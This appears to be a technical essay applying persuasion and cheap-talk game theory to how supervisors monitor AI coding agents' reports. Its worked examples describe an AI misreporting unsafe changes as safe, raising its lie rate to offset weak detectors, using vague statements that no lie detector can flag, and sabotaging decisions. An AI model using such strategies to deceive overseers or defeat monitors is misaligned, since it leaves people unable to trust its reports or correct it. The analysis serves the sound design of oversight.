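| Detection rate *q* | Unsafe changes called "safe" | Safe changes called "unsafe" | Right decisions, adapting AI | Right decisions, AI fixed as agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 1 | any | any | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With perfect detection, the supervisor learns the state whatever the AI reports, so one reporting rule is as good for it as another.

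Above the critical rate, the share of right decisions is 1/(2 − *q*), which rises faster as *q* increases. Raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.05, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.09. With agent B, every 0.1 increase in *q* adds 0.03.

Min and Ederer point out that a receiver should pay for detection only if doing so raises the detection rate above the critical rate. At the costs assumed earlier, a supervisor who thinks she is dealing with agent B buys *q* = 1/3. If the AI adapts, it raises the share of unsafe changes it reports falsely from 1/2 to 3/4, and she gains nothing from the 0.06 she spent.

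She couldn't have discovered this by studying the AI without a monitor, because at *q* = 0 an adapting AI behaves exactly like agent B. Even a trial of the monitor could mislead her if the AI adapts only when someone retrains it. A trial between two rounds of training would show the full benefit for agent B, but it would disappear after the next round.

### Monitors that check something else

Min and Ederer also consider monitors that raise false alarms. If the false-alarm rate *f* is low and *q* is below the critical rate, the AI loses some approvals, but the supervisor still gains nothing. At *q* = 0.25 and *f* = 0.05, the AI wins approval for 63% of changes instead of 67%, and the supervisor is still right 2/3 of the time. More false alarms can help the supervisor. By the paper's formulas, once *f* passes about 0.09 at this detection rate, the AI does better if it calls every safe change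 "unsafe". A flagged "unsafe" report is then good evidence that the change is safe, and at *f* = 0.1 the supervisor is right 72% of the time.

A monitor that sometimes confirms true reports gives both sides the same payoffs as lie detection, where the monitor sometimes flags false ones, because the AI reverses its reporting rule.

The result is very different if the monitor reveals the state itself with probability *q*, whatever the AI reported. The report then matters only when the supervisor doesn't learn the state, so the AI faces the ordinary persuasion problem and keeps behaving like agent B at every *q*. The supervisor is right with probability 2/3 + *q*/3 (last column of the table). The colleague who checks some reports without mistakes and records which ones he checked is a monitor of this kind. If he checks half of them and passes on only his flags, an AI that adapts removes all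 the benefit of his checks. If he also passes on the clearances, the supervisor is right 83% of the time. With a fixed agent B, the clearances would have made no difference.

Checking the code instead of the report doesn't guarantee that a monitor will help. Suppose a test suite fails an unsafe change with probability *q* and never fails a safe one. The AI can't escape the tests by calling unsafe changes "unsafe", so at *q* = 0.75 the supervisor is right 83% of the time instead of 80%. But up to *q* = 0.5, the AI can offset better tests by misreporting more unsafe changes, and the supervisor gains nothing. The colleague's clearances help because they prove that a change is safe, while a change that passes this test suite may have a problem the tests missed.

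### Richer reports

Lie detection becomes useless at any accuracy if the AI can make vague statements. Suppose it can also report "this change may or may not be safe", which is always true. It says this about every safe change and half of the unsafe ones, and calls the rest "unsafe". The supervisor approves the vague reports because half of them concern safe changes, so both sides get the same outcome as they would without a monitor. Even a perfect lie detector would flag nothing, because none of the reports is false. For a coding agent, this may be a more practical problem than calling safe changes "unsafe", since phrases like "this should work" are natural in a summary. A monitor would have to look for evasive and incomplete reports as well as false ones.

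Min and Ederer prove that detection is equally useless when there are three or more states, even if the AI has to name one. Suppose a change is equally likely to be safe, slightly faulty or dangerous, with quality scores of 1, 1/2 and 0 respectively. The supervisor approves it if its expected score is at least 3/4. The AI can report "dangerous" whenever the change is safe or slightly faulty, and "safe" whenever it is dangerous, so every report is false. The supervisor, who knows this rule, approves the changes that the AI calls "dangerous" because their average score is exactly 3/4. From a flag, she learns only that such a change isn't dangerous, which she already knew. It is hard to imagine a real supervisor reading "dangerous" as a recommendation to approve, so the example is better evidence about the limits of literal lie detection than about what an AI is likely to do.

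Giving the supervisor more options can help her. For example, if she can also choose a limited release, even weak detection may leave the AI worse off. Weak detection doesn't have this effect if her default is the AI's least or most preferred option.

When the supervisor's default is the one the AI prefers, weak detection can be worthless for another reason. Suppose the prior is 0.6 and the threshold is 1/2, so the supervisor approves by default. The AI can report "unsafe" every time, and as long as *q* is at most 1/3, an unflagged report leaves her belief at 1/2 or higher, so she still approves. With agent A, the same supervisor gained from every increase in *q*. Min and Ederer note that this AI would rather say nothing, so the case matters only where a report is compulsory, as a coding agent's summary usually is.

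A single report can also cover many changes at once. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a similar case without a monitor. An AI wants a user to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible, while the user wants to answer as many as possible correctly. If the answers are independent, the AI can treat each question as a separate persuasion problem, and the user does no better than with her prior alone. If they are correlated, she may do better, because a signal that gets a "yes" on one question can also reveal information about another that the AI would prefer to hide.

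To put an upper limit on that gain, the paper considers a simple strategy for the AI. The AI draws a second, imaginary set of answers from the prior and shows the user both sets without telling her which is real. Each is equally likely to be the real one, so she is willing to say "yes" wherever either set has a "yes". The AI's best strategy must get at least as many yeses from her as this one, and the more yeses it gets, the lower the limit on her accuracy. Yachbes and Tardos use this to show that she can get at most halfway from her score with the prior alone to a perfect score. If one change in three is safe, reports on a correlated batch could therefore raise her share of right decisions from 2/3 to at most 5/6. In a six-question example they construct, the user does 26% better than with her prior.

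### Does an AI agent behave like this?

Min and Ederer themselves offer only anecdotal evidence that senders lie more under closer checking. They mention that Donald Trump's rate of false claims rose while fact-checking of him increased, but much else changed in those years. Whether the model fits an AI agent depends mainly on whether its premises hold for that agent.

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a company that commits by fixing a language model's weights and deploying it. This seems reasonable for an agent that reports out of habit from training, since the weights don't change when one supervisor stops believing it. It is less convincing for an agent that reasons about each report before writing it, because fixed weights can still produce a new calculation every time. Min and Ederer find much the same pattern if the commitment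 binds with a high enough probability. Without a monitor, the commitment model is useful even if commitment fails, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can't gain more in any other communication game than it could with commitment. In the running example, this means no AI could get a fully rational supervisor to approve more than 2/3 of its changes.

To be stable, a reporting rule must also win the most approvals, and some process has to select for that. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback does this, because it rewards text that makes the reader believe the model complied with instructions. On this view, training turns the model's text into a persuasion signal. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that models misreport at the rates the theory predicts, or that those rates rise with detection. The result also depends on who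 gives the feedback. Raters who believed every "safe" report would train an AI to behave like agent A. To produce agent B, raters would have to stop approving "safe" reports once more than half of them were false.

An AI whose false reports are honest mistakes doesn't seek approval in every state, so the column for agent B probably describes it better. The incentive also changes if the AI is penalized for flags in training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), models lied less when trained with a detector that had a higher detection rate, which is the opposite of what happens here without a penalty.

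Agent B's rule also requires the AI to randomise, since it calls some unsafe changes "safe" and others "unsafe". Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, work out when a sender needs to do this. In the running example without a monitor, an AI that had to give the same report for every unsafe change would get the most approvals by being honest, because it would get none by always reporting "safe". With a monitor of *q* = 0.5, it would get more approvals by lying, because the supervisor would approve unflagged reports even from an AI that always said "safe". The AI would switch from complete honesty to agent A's behaviour, and the supervisor's share of right decisions would drop from 1 to 2/3. This case is probably rare, since language models' output is usually partly random, and even a deterministic program could use an irrelevant detail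 of the task to determine when it lies.

The hardest premise to accept is that the supervisor knows how often the AI lies in each state. Collina and colleagues also assume that the user knows each AI's rule. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025), the receiver instead learns the true state after each round and estimates the sender's rule from past rounds. The sender's possible loss is smaller when there are more rounds, when there are fewer different signals, and when the receiver's beliefs are further from the point at which she would change her action.

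An optimal persuader leaves the supervisor indifferent between approving and rejecting, so even a small error in her estimate can change her decision. Suppose half of an AI's "safe" reports are true, there is no monitor, and the supervisor approves if most of the past "safe" reports she has seen were true. With any odd number of past reports, she is as likely to have seen a majority of false ones as a majority of true ones. She therefore approves only half of the "safe" reports on average, or a third of all changes, which is the same share she would approve if the AI told the truth.

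An AI facing such a supervisor should leave a margin. If 60% of its "safe" reports were true, she would be right 78% of the time once she had learned to trust them. But detection below the critical rate would still not make her right more often if the AI kept the same margin, because it would replace each lie the monitor caught with another. In practice she might also learn slowly, since she may never find out whether a change she rejected was safe.

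Competition between AIs could also limit persuasion. Collina and colleagues prove that a user can do about as well with several misaligned AIs as with one perfectly aligned AI if a weighted combination of the AIs' goals is close to her own. In one of their examples, a doctor consults several AIs that all want good treatment for the patient, but each also favours a different company's drugs, so the biases cancel out. This wouldn't work with two coding agents if one cared only about getting a change approved and the other only about getting it rejected. No combination of those goals depends on whether the change is safe, so at least one agent would also have to care about safety.

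### Noise and detection

Like a monitor, a noisy channel can limit persuasion. But if the AI's reporting rule stays the same, noise reduces the supervisor's information, while detection adds to it.

Suppose another model summarises the AI's reports for a busy supervisor and reverses one in ten. Some safe changes then reach her as "unsafe". Some unsafe changes that the AI reported truthfully reach her as "safe", and these count towards the share of false "safe" reports she can tolerate. The AI does best by lying *less*, calling 44% of unsafe changes "safe" instead of 50%, and she approves 60% of all changes instead of 67%. When detection is below the critical rate, by contrast, the AI lies more and loses no approvals. The supervisor is right 2/3 of the time in both cases.

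Tsakas and Tsakas (2018), in *Noisy Persuasion*, found that more noise often benefits the sender, though not when the two channels have a similar basic structure. The published version, *Noisy persuasion* (2021), shows that with a certain symmetric kind of noise, the sender in the prosecutor's problem gains from having more messages available, so he prefers to make communication more complicated. By contrast, Min and Ederer show that better lie detection never benefits a sender who can commit.

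An AI that reports on many changes can also get around noise. Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, show that the amount of information the channel can carry limits the sender's payoff. With many independent copies of the same problem, the sender can get arbitrarily close to this limit by handling them jointly. In the running example, agent B's reports carry about 0.25 bits of information per change, while complete honesty would take 0.92. A channel that reverses one report in ten can carry 0.53 bits per report. Over a long series of changes, the AI could therefore regain nearly all of the approvals it lost to noise, even though the channel carries too little information for complete honesty.

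The AI may also have a noisy view of the state. *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (2023) shows that a platform with only an imperfect prediction of the state has fewer ways to influence its users' beliefs than one that knows the state. In the running example, a coding agent that judged safety correctly only 90% of the time could win approval for at most 63% of its changes. It would mistake some safe changes for unsafe ones and call some of those "unsafe", which would leave fewer safe changes among the approved ones to balance the unsafe ones.

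## When the AI cannot bind itself to a way of reporting

Agent B admits that half of its unsafe changes are unsafe, and those admissions make its "safe" reports credible enough for the supervisor to approve. But each admission loses B an approval it could have had by reporting "safe". An AI that decides what to report one change at a time has no reason to make these admissions. It reports "safe" every time, so the supervisor learns nothing and rejects everything. She is right about 2/3 of the changes, as she was when the AI could commit, but the AI now gets no approvals.

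Economists call reports like these *cheap talk*. The sender gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them, so a listener should believe them only to the extent that she and the sender share the same interests.

### How much cheap talk can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model in 1982. The memory example, in which the supervisor's loss is the square of her error, fits it well. Suppose a program needs between 0 and 100 GB, with every amount equally likely, and the AI knows the amount. The AI's loss is also a squared error, but it is smallest when the supervisor reserves 10 GB more than the program needs.

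The AI can't credibly report the exact amount, because if the supervisor believed every number, the AI would add 10 GB to each. It can credibly say only whether the program needs more or less than 30 GB. The supervisor then reserves the middle of the reported range, which is 15 GB after "less" and 65 GB after "more". If the program needs exactly 30 GB, the AI would like 40 GB, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the program needs less than 30 GB, the AI prefers to say "less", and if it needs more, the AI prefers to say "more", so it has no reason to misreport.

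In general, if the AI's bias is a fraction *b* of the whole range, it can credibly distinguish *N* intervals only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. Here *b* = 0.1, so the AI can distinguish at most two intervals. Once *b* reaches 1/4, it can't credibly say anything.

### How a weak monitor can make the AI truthful

In *Lies and consequences*, Balbuzanov (2019) adds a monitor that catches a false report with probability *q* and never flags a true one. For any *q* between about 0.04 and 0.98, the AI in the memory example can report the exact amount and be believed.

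The supervisor believes every unflagged number. If the monitor flags a claim, she reserves 100 GB when the claim was under 50 GB and nothing when it was 50 GB or more. A lie is therefore a gamble between two reservations at least 50 GB apart, and the AI's expected loss is at least the variance of that gamble, *q*(1 − *q*) × 50². If the AI tells the truth, it gets 10 GB less than its preferred amount, for a loss of 10² = 100. Telling the truth is better for every program if *q*(1 − *q*) × 2,500 is at least 100, which is already true at a detection rate of *q* = 0.05. At that rate, claiming 50 GB is most attractive when the program needs 37.5 GB, and the expected loss from the lie is then 119.

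A nearly perfect monitor breaks this arrangement, because the AI can lie in order to be caught. Take *q* = 0.99 and a false claim of 10 GB. If the supervisor reserved 20 GB or less after catching the lie, an AI whose program needs no memory would make the claim. It would lose at most 100 if caught, no more than from telling the truth, and nothing if undetected. So she has to reserve more than 20 GB. But then an AI whose program needs 10 GB less than that reservation would also claim 10 GB, because being caught gets it exactly the memory it wants. The 1% chance of going undetected adds at most 81 to its expected loss, which is still less than it would lose by telling the truth. No reservation therefore deters both lies. A perfect monitor would always catch the first AI, so reserving nothing after every flag would be enough.

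For squared losses and *b* up to 1/4, the full range is

½ − ½√(1 − 16b²) ≤ q ≤ ½ + ½√(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²)

together with *q* = 1. It shrinks as the two sides' interests diverge. At *b* = 0.2 it runs from 0.20 to 0.87, and at *b* = 0.25 only *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 1 remain.

Vague reports remove the upper limit, and Balbuzanov shows that exact communication is then possible at every detection rate above the lower limit. Suppose the AI says "at least 40 GB" and the supervisor takes this to mean exactly 40. An AI whose program needs 90 GB can no longer get caught by making that report, because the report is true of its program. With commitment, vague reports made detection useless because the AI used "may or may not be safe" so often for safe changes that the supervisor had reason to approve. Without commitment, she instead assumes the least favourable amount consistent with the report.

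Under this result, truthful reporting is possible but not guaranteed. Even with a monitor, the AI can still say only "more" or "less", although both sides would do better with the truth. (The AI's expected loss is 408 with two reports and 100 with exact ones.) The supervisor's response to a flag is also odd. If the monitor flags a claim of 60 GB, she takes it as a sign that the program needs nothing at all. Bayes' rule allows this because a truthful AI never causes a flag, but an engineer seems unlikely to draw that conclusion.

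False alarms are a more serious problem for applying the result to real monitors. If the AI always told the truth, the supervisor would conclude that every flag was a false alarm. She would then ignore flags, and the AI could lie freely. So any false-alarm rate above zero rules out fully truthful reporting of this kind.

### Opposed interests and a graded decision

An AI that wants approval for every change shares no interest with the supervisor, so Balbuzanov's result doesn't apply to it. A monitor can still make lying less attractive if the AI gains something by being honest. Min and Ederer report that *Communication with Detectable Deceit* (Dziuda and Salas, 2018) finds that detection reduces lying when the two sides have opposed interests and the sender can't commit to a way of reporting.

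Suppose, for example, that a change has a quality score between 0 and 1, with all scores equally likely. The supervisor releases the change to a share of users equal to the score she expects, and the AI always wants the widest release. The monitor catches lies with probability *q* and raises no false alarms. In one equilibrium, meaning a pattern of reports and responses that neither side gains by leaving, the AI lies only about scores below

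c = 2(1 − q)/(4 − 3q)

and claims a score above

h = (2 − q)/(4 − 3q)

At *q* = 0.5, the AI lies about scores below 0.4, claiming they are above 0.6. It reports scores between 0.4 and 0.6 honestly, and the supervisor believes it. Reports above 0.6 are a mix of honest ones and undetected lies, so the supervisor treats them all as 0.6. If the AI lies, it gets a release of 0.6 when the lie escapes the monitor and 0.2, the average of the scores it lies about, when the lie is caught. The average release from lying is 0.4, so the AI prefers to be honest when its score is above 0.4. When *q* rises to 0.9, the AI lies about only 15% of changes, down from 40%.

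The outcome depends heavily on what the supervisor would believe after a report that nobody is expected to make. If she took a flagged claim of 0.5 to mean that the true score was near 1, the AI would claim 0.5 for the worst changes. The example assumes that she attributes such a flag to the usual liars and takes an unflagged low score literally. Dziuda and Salas impose two assumptions on these beliefs, in a special environment, to obtain a single informative equilibrium. Without such restrictions there can be many equilibria, so it is hard to say what better detection does.

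An AI has less reason to be honest when the supervisor can only approve or reject a change. If the AI admits that a change is unsafe, the supervisor rejects it, which is the worst outcome for the AI, so a flag can't leave it worse off than admitting the problem would.

### An AI that wants the wrong decision

*Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) considers a sender who wants the receiver to be wrong in both states. In its application, the sender defends a computer network by disguising decoy machines as real ones, and the receiver is an attacker with a tool for spotting decoys. In the running example, the sender would be a saboteur that gains both when the supervisor rejects a safe change and when she approves an unsafe one.

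Their detector makes both kinds of error. Monitor 2, for example, has *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. If approving an unsafe change is as bad as rejecting a safe one, the supervisor ignores both the report and the monitor and relies on her prior when fewer than 18% or more than 82% of changes are safe. Between those values, the supervisor and the saboteur both have to randomise, because either could exploit a predictable opponent. When one change in three is safe, the saboteur calls 94% of the unsafe changes "safe" and 58% of the safe ones "unsafe".

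The supervisor does the opposite of what a flagged report recommends. She follows unflagged reports 10 times out of 11 and does the opposite the other time. This makes her right 82% of the time whatever the AI reports, so she can use the policy without knowing how often the AI lies. But she would also be right only 82% of the time with an honest AI.

Monitor 1, with *q* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.40, guarantees that she is right only 70% of the time, although with agent A she was right equally often with either monitor. Yet the saboteur is more honest under Monitor 1, where 70% of its reports are true, compared with 18% under Monitor 2. Pawlick and colleagues prove that, when both mistakes are equally bad and the equilibrium is unique, at least half of the reports are true if *q* is greater than 1 − *f*, and at most half if it is smaller. But more honest reports don't necessarily lead to better decisions.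 In their numerical experiments, for a given difference between *q* and *f*, the receiver does best when the detector misses lies as often as it raises false alarms.

They also find numerically that a deceptive sender sometimes benefits from an accurate detector. Without a monitor, the supervisor rejects every change, so a saboteur gets all 100 safe changes rejected but none of the 200 unsafe ones approved. With Monitor 2, it gets 18 of the safe changes rejected and 36 of the unsafe ones approved. The saboteur prefers that the supervisor have the monitor if it cares more than 2.25 times as much about an unsafe approval as about a safe rejection.

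### When commitment sometimes fails

An AI may be able to commit only some of the time. Min and Ederer model this by letting it announce a reporting rule that binds with probability *α*. Otherwise it can report anything, and the supervisor can't tell whether the rule was binding. This might describe an agent whose trained habits determine some but not all of its reports.

Suppose *α* = 1/3, *f* = 0 and the AI always wants approval. Of 300 changes, 100 are safe and 200 are unsafe. Even if the AI announces complete honesty, it can still lie about two thirds of the unsafe changes, or about 133, and it would do so if the supervisor approved unflagged "safe" reports. She can tolerate at most 100 missed lies, since only 100 changes are safe. The monitor must therefore catch at least a quarter of the lies before she will approve any unflagged "safe" report.

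When *q* is below 0.25, she rejects everything that the monitor doesn't flag. The AI can get an approval only if the monitor proves that a change is safe, so it falsely reports the safe changes as "unsafe" for the monitor to catch. At *q* = 0.24, the monitor catches 24 of these 100 reports. She approves those 24 changes and rejects the rest, so she decides correctly on 224 of the 300 changes, or about 75%.

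At *q* = 0.25, unflagged "safe" reports become just credible enough for her to approve the changes. The AI now calls the safe changes "safe", and 100 of its lies about unsafe ones get past the monitor. She approves 200 changes, half of them unsafe, and is right about only 200 of the 300, which is 24 fewer than with a slightly worse monitor. Up to *q* = 0.5, the AI offsets every further improvement in the monitor by announcing a less honest rule. Above 0.5, it says "safe" every time, and her share of right decisions is 1/3 + 2*q*/3.

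The better monitor hurts her because it changes what the AI reports. Before the switch, each flag identified a safe change that she would otherwise have rejected. Afterwards, the flags identify only unsafe changes, and an unflagged report leaves her indifferent between approving and rejecting. If she could bind herself to approve only changes that the monitor had proved safe, she would be right with probability 2/3 + *q*/3 at every detection rate. She already does this below *q* = 0.25, but from there until detection is perfect, binding herself would make her right more often.

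The drop depends on two further assumptions. The first is that the AI is willing to call safe changes "unsafe", which a coding agent may never learn to do. The second is that when more than one pattern of behaviour is consistent, the calculation selects the one that is best for the AI. The pattern found below *q* = 0.25 is still consistent above it, and she would keep gaining if both sides stayed with it.

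Min and Ederer also prove that, at a fixed detection rate, more commitment never hurts the AI and never helps the supervisor. In the running example, the early gain from detection disappears once *α* reaches 1/2. With no commitment, the gain lasts longer, and the supervisor's share of right decisions rises to almost 83% before dropping back to 67% at *q* = 0.5.

### When lying itself is costly

An AI might also have a reason to avoid false reports whether or not anyone would catch them. For people, that reason can be the effort of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. In cheap-talk experiments by Cabrales, Feri and colleagues (2025), some participants seemed averse to lying, but many senders deceived receivers even when their interests didn't conflict. For an AI, the reason would have to come from training.

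Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. The sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it. In the memory example, suppose the AI loses *k* times the square of its exaggeration. If memory had no upper limit, the AI could add *b*/*k* to every report, with *b* now measured in gigabytes, and the supervisor could subtract it again. At that point, the AI would lose as much by exaggerating slightly more as it would gain from the larger reservation. The supervisor learns the exact amount, so the AI takes the loss from exaggerating without deceiving her. It can't avoid that loss by reporting honestly, because she would still subtract *b*/*k* from an honest report.

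With *b* = 10, the AI exaggerates by 10 GB when *k* = 1 and by 1,000 GB when *k* = 0.01. But no program in the example needs more than 100 GB, so an AI with a large program runs out of higher numbers to report. Kartik shows that when the state has an upper limit, reports cannot fully reveal it, however large the penalty for lying. Reports can still distinguish low amounts, but some of the highest amounts get the same report.

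Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, have no such limit. They find that communication becomes fully revealing as the cost of lying shrinks towards zero, but can't be fully revealing when that cost is exactly zero. In their model, words describe the state imperfectly, so even a literally truthful report contains some noise. The sender wants the receiver's estimate to be high. It bears a lying cost, with weight *c*, for departing from the literal report, and a deception cost, with weight *e*, for leaving the receiver with a wrong belief.

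When *c* is small, the sender cares little about the literal wording and chooses the report for the belief it will produce, which filters out the noise. But *c* can't be zero, because then nothing would stop the sender from exaggerating a little more than the receiver expected. Suppose the sender knows the state exactly, and the variance of the state, the variance of the noise and *e* are all 1. Cutting *c* from 1 to 0.01 then raises the share of the state's variance that the report explains from 72% to 99.99%, and the average exaggeration from 0.6 to 99.

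If the deception cost *e* is zero, the paper's equation for the receiver's response gives the same answer for every positive *c*, so the noise never disappears. The sender's costs grow without limit as *c* shrinks, and Bertomeu and Cheynel point out that a sender with a choice would probably refuse to communicate. They prefer high deception costs combined with some tolerance for literal untruths.

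An AI that can say only "safe" or "unsafe" can't exaggerate, so small penalties for lying have much less effect. Suppose approval is worth 1 to the AI, each false report carries a penalty of 0.7, and the AI can't commit to a way of reporting. Without a monitor, it calls half of the unsafe changes "safe", and the supervisor approves 70% of its "safe" reports. She is still right only 2/3 of the time. As monitoring precision *q* rises to 0.3, the AI lies about more of the unsafe changes, up to 71% of them, and her accuracy doesn't improve. Above 0.3, lies succeed too rarely to be worth the penalty, so the AI becomes honest and she can be right every time.

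### The same monitor under different assumptions

The table gives the supervisor's share of right decisions in the running example, with no false alarms.

| What the AI is like | *q* = 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants approval, always bound by its rule | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Wants approval, bound a third of the time | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
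| Wants approval, never bound | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Wants the wrong decision, never bound | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Wants approval, never bound, lying costs 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wants the right decision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the AI can commit to a reporting rule, weak detection is worthless because the AI can adjust the rule to offset it. Removing some or all of that commitment produces the early gain and the later drop. A penalty for lying replaces gradual improvement with a jump at the point where the AI no longer benefits from lying. If the AI agrees with the supervisor about unsafe changes, it has nothing to hide, so the monitor is unnecessary in this example. Balbuzanov's intermediate case, in which a weak monitor produces complete honesty, requires a graded decision like the memory reservation,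 where the two sides can agree on the direction but differ on the amount.

Without a monitor, the first five rows are identical. A supervisor who knows only how often she has been right can't tell which of these rows describes her AI, or whether a better monitor would help.

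## Monitoring that rewards and penalises the AI

In most of the models so far, a flag only meant that the AI lost an approval. But a developer can also use flags to lower the AI's reward in training, and an operator can take away permissions in response to them. Even a fairly weak monitor can then make the AI honest, as long as someone keeps checking and imposes the penalty.

### When honesty pays

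Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than other uses of their time and resources. The same calculation applies to an AI agent that could call an unsafe change "safe".

Let *g* be the AI's gain from a false report that the monitor misses, and *L* the penalty for any flag, correct or not. A false report brings *g* with probability 1 − *q* and costs *L* with probability *q*. A true report costs *L* with probability *f*. Honesty is therefore at least as good for the AI if −*fL* ≥ *g*(1 − *q*) − *qL*, which rearranges to

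(q − f)L ≥ g(1 − q)

The detection rate must be at least (*g* + *fL*)/(*g* + *L*). With *g* = 1, that gives:

| Penalty *L* | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.05 | *f* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.325 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.145 | 0.190 |
| 99 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.109 |

A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection, but only if the detection rate *q* is above the false-alarm rate *f*. If the two rates are equal, the AI is penalised as often for telling the truth as for lying. If the penalty *L* is zero, as it was for the senders who didn't mind being caught, honesty requires perfect detection.

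Becker mentions a common view among people with judicial experience that the chance of conviction affects the number of offences more than the severity of the punishment does, and says that no prominent theory explained it. In this model, the chance of being caught matters more because an AI that is caught loses its gain as well as paying the penalty. With *g* = 1 and *L* = 3, raising *q* by a tenth lowers the expected payoff from a false report by a third more than raising *L* by a tenth does.

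In the running example, suppose the AI wants approval, can't commit to a way of reporting and incurs a penalty of 3 for each flag, and that *f* = 0. At *q* = 0.2, the AI reports 62.5% of the unsafe changes as safe. The supervisor approves three quarters of the changes that are reported safe and not flagged, and she is right 2/3 of the time, as she would be with no monitor. At *q* = 0.25, the AI loses nothing by being honest and the supervisor can be right every time, which makes the monitor worth the full 1/3.

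False alarms complicate this. If the AI is honest, every flag is a false alarm, so a supervisor who knows this will approve the flagged changes too. A lie then brings the AI its gain even when the monitor flags it, and the condition becomes

(q − f)L ≥ g

With *L* = 3 and *f* = 0.1, the required detection rate rises from 0.325 to 0.433. At *q* = 0.4, the AI lies about one unsafe change in eight, which is just often enough to make the flags worth acting on, and the supervisor is right 92% of the time. She would do better to commit to rejecting everything flagged. She would then reject one safe change in ten, which is an error in about 3% of all decisions, but the AI would be honest.

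A monitor that deters lying with a smaller penalty can still penalise an honest AI more on average. If the supervisor rejects flagged changes, Monitor 1 (*q* = 0.95, *f* = 0.40) needs a penalty of only 0.09, while Monitor 2 (*q* = 0.80, *f* = 0.10) needs 0.29. An honest AI would incur an average penalty of 0.036 per report under Monitor 1 and 0.029 under Monitor 2. This difference matters if the penalty also hurts the operator, as when she takes permissions away from a useful agent. If lies benefit the AI even when flagged, Monitor 2 both needs a smaller penalty and penalises an honest AI less on average. Deterrence then depends only on *q* − *f*, so the alarm setting that deters best doesn't depend on how common false reports are.

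### When the monitor decides whether to look

These calculations assume that the monitor checks every report. When checks take time or other resources, the monitor may prefer to skip some, and economists study that choice in the *inspection game*. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to two language models. A *solver* answers a question, and an *auditor* decides whether to send the answer for a more thorough review. In this paper, a model has an incentive to do something if training makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

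The solver's answer is either aligned or misaligned. The solver gets *r*_M if a review finds the answer misaligned, and *r*_A otherwise. It also gains Ω from a misaligned answer, even if the answer is caught, because earlier training may have favoured answers that are persuasive but wrong. The auditor gets *r*_catch for catching a misaligned answer, loses *r*_fp for sending an aligned one to review, and loses *r*_audit for every audit. In the basic model, reviews are always right.

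If the solver were always aligned, the auditor would save money by not auditing. Without audits the solver would misbehave, which would make auditing worthwhile again, and that would bring the solver back into line. So when Ω is positive but smaller than *r*_A − *r*_M, both sides have to randomise, and each must leave the other indifferent:

share of aligned answers = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

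share of answers audited = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The solver's penalty changes the audit rate but not the share of misaligned answers. Suppose that Ω = 1, *r*_A − *r*_M = 3, *r*_catch = 1, *r*_fp = 0.2 and *r*_audit = 0.1. The auditor then checks a third of the answers, and 25% of all answers are misaligned. If the penalty gap, *r*_A − *r*_M, triples to 9, the auditor checks only a ninth of the answers. The share of misaligned answers stays at 25%, but the share that are both misaligned and unaudited rises from 17% to 22%. Doubling the auditor's reward for a catch instead cuts the share of misaligned answers to 14%. Agarwal and colleagues cite *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime*, a 1990 article on such games by George Tsebelis.

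The result depends on the auditor being free to stop auditing. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies a principal, such as a benefits agency that checks claims, who commits to an audit policy in advance. It proves that, with this commitment, heavier penalties and cheaper audits can only help the principal. If the penalty doubles, she can halve the audit rate, which deters just as well and costs less.

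In one of their examples, half of the applicants are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2. Anyone caught wrongly claiming 2 pays a penalty of 4. If the principal audits slightly more than a quarter of the claims for 2, everyone is honest and her payoff is close to 1.875. If she audits exactly a quarter, the applicants entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst case they all lie and she gets 0.25. A principal who isn't sure of the applicants' gains or of her own detection rate should therefore audit somewhat more than the formula requires.

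Automated monitoring may be easier to commit to than human inspection. A program that checks a random tenth of all reports will keep doing so even if it finds nothing for a year. But an operator may still turn it off to save money, and a developer who trains the auditor alongside the solver gives up the advantage of commitment.

### When reviews can be wrong

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues let the review make mistakes. Suppose it condemns a misaligned answer with probability *q* and an aligned one with probability *f*, and that the solver never misbehaves by accident. The audit rate that leaves the solver indifferent is then

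Ω / ((q − f)(r_A − r_M))

In the numerical example, this rate is 33% with perfect reviews, 48% with reviews as accurate as Monitor 2, and 61% with reviews as accurate as Monitor 1. If the solver also does the opposite of what it intends with probability *ε*, the rate must be higher by a factor of 1/(1 − 2*ε*).

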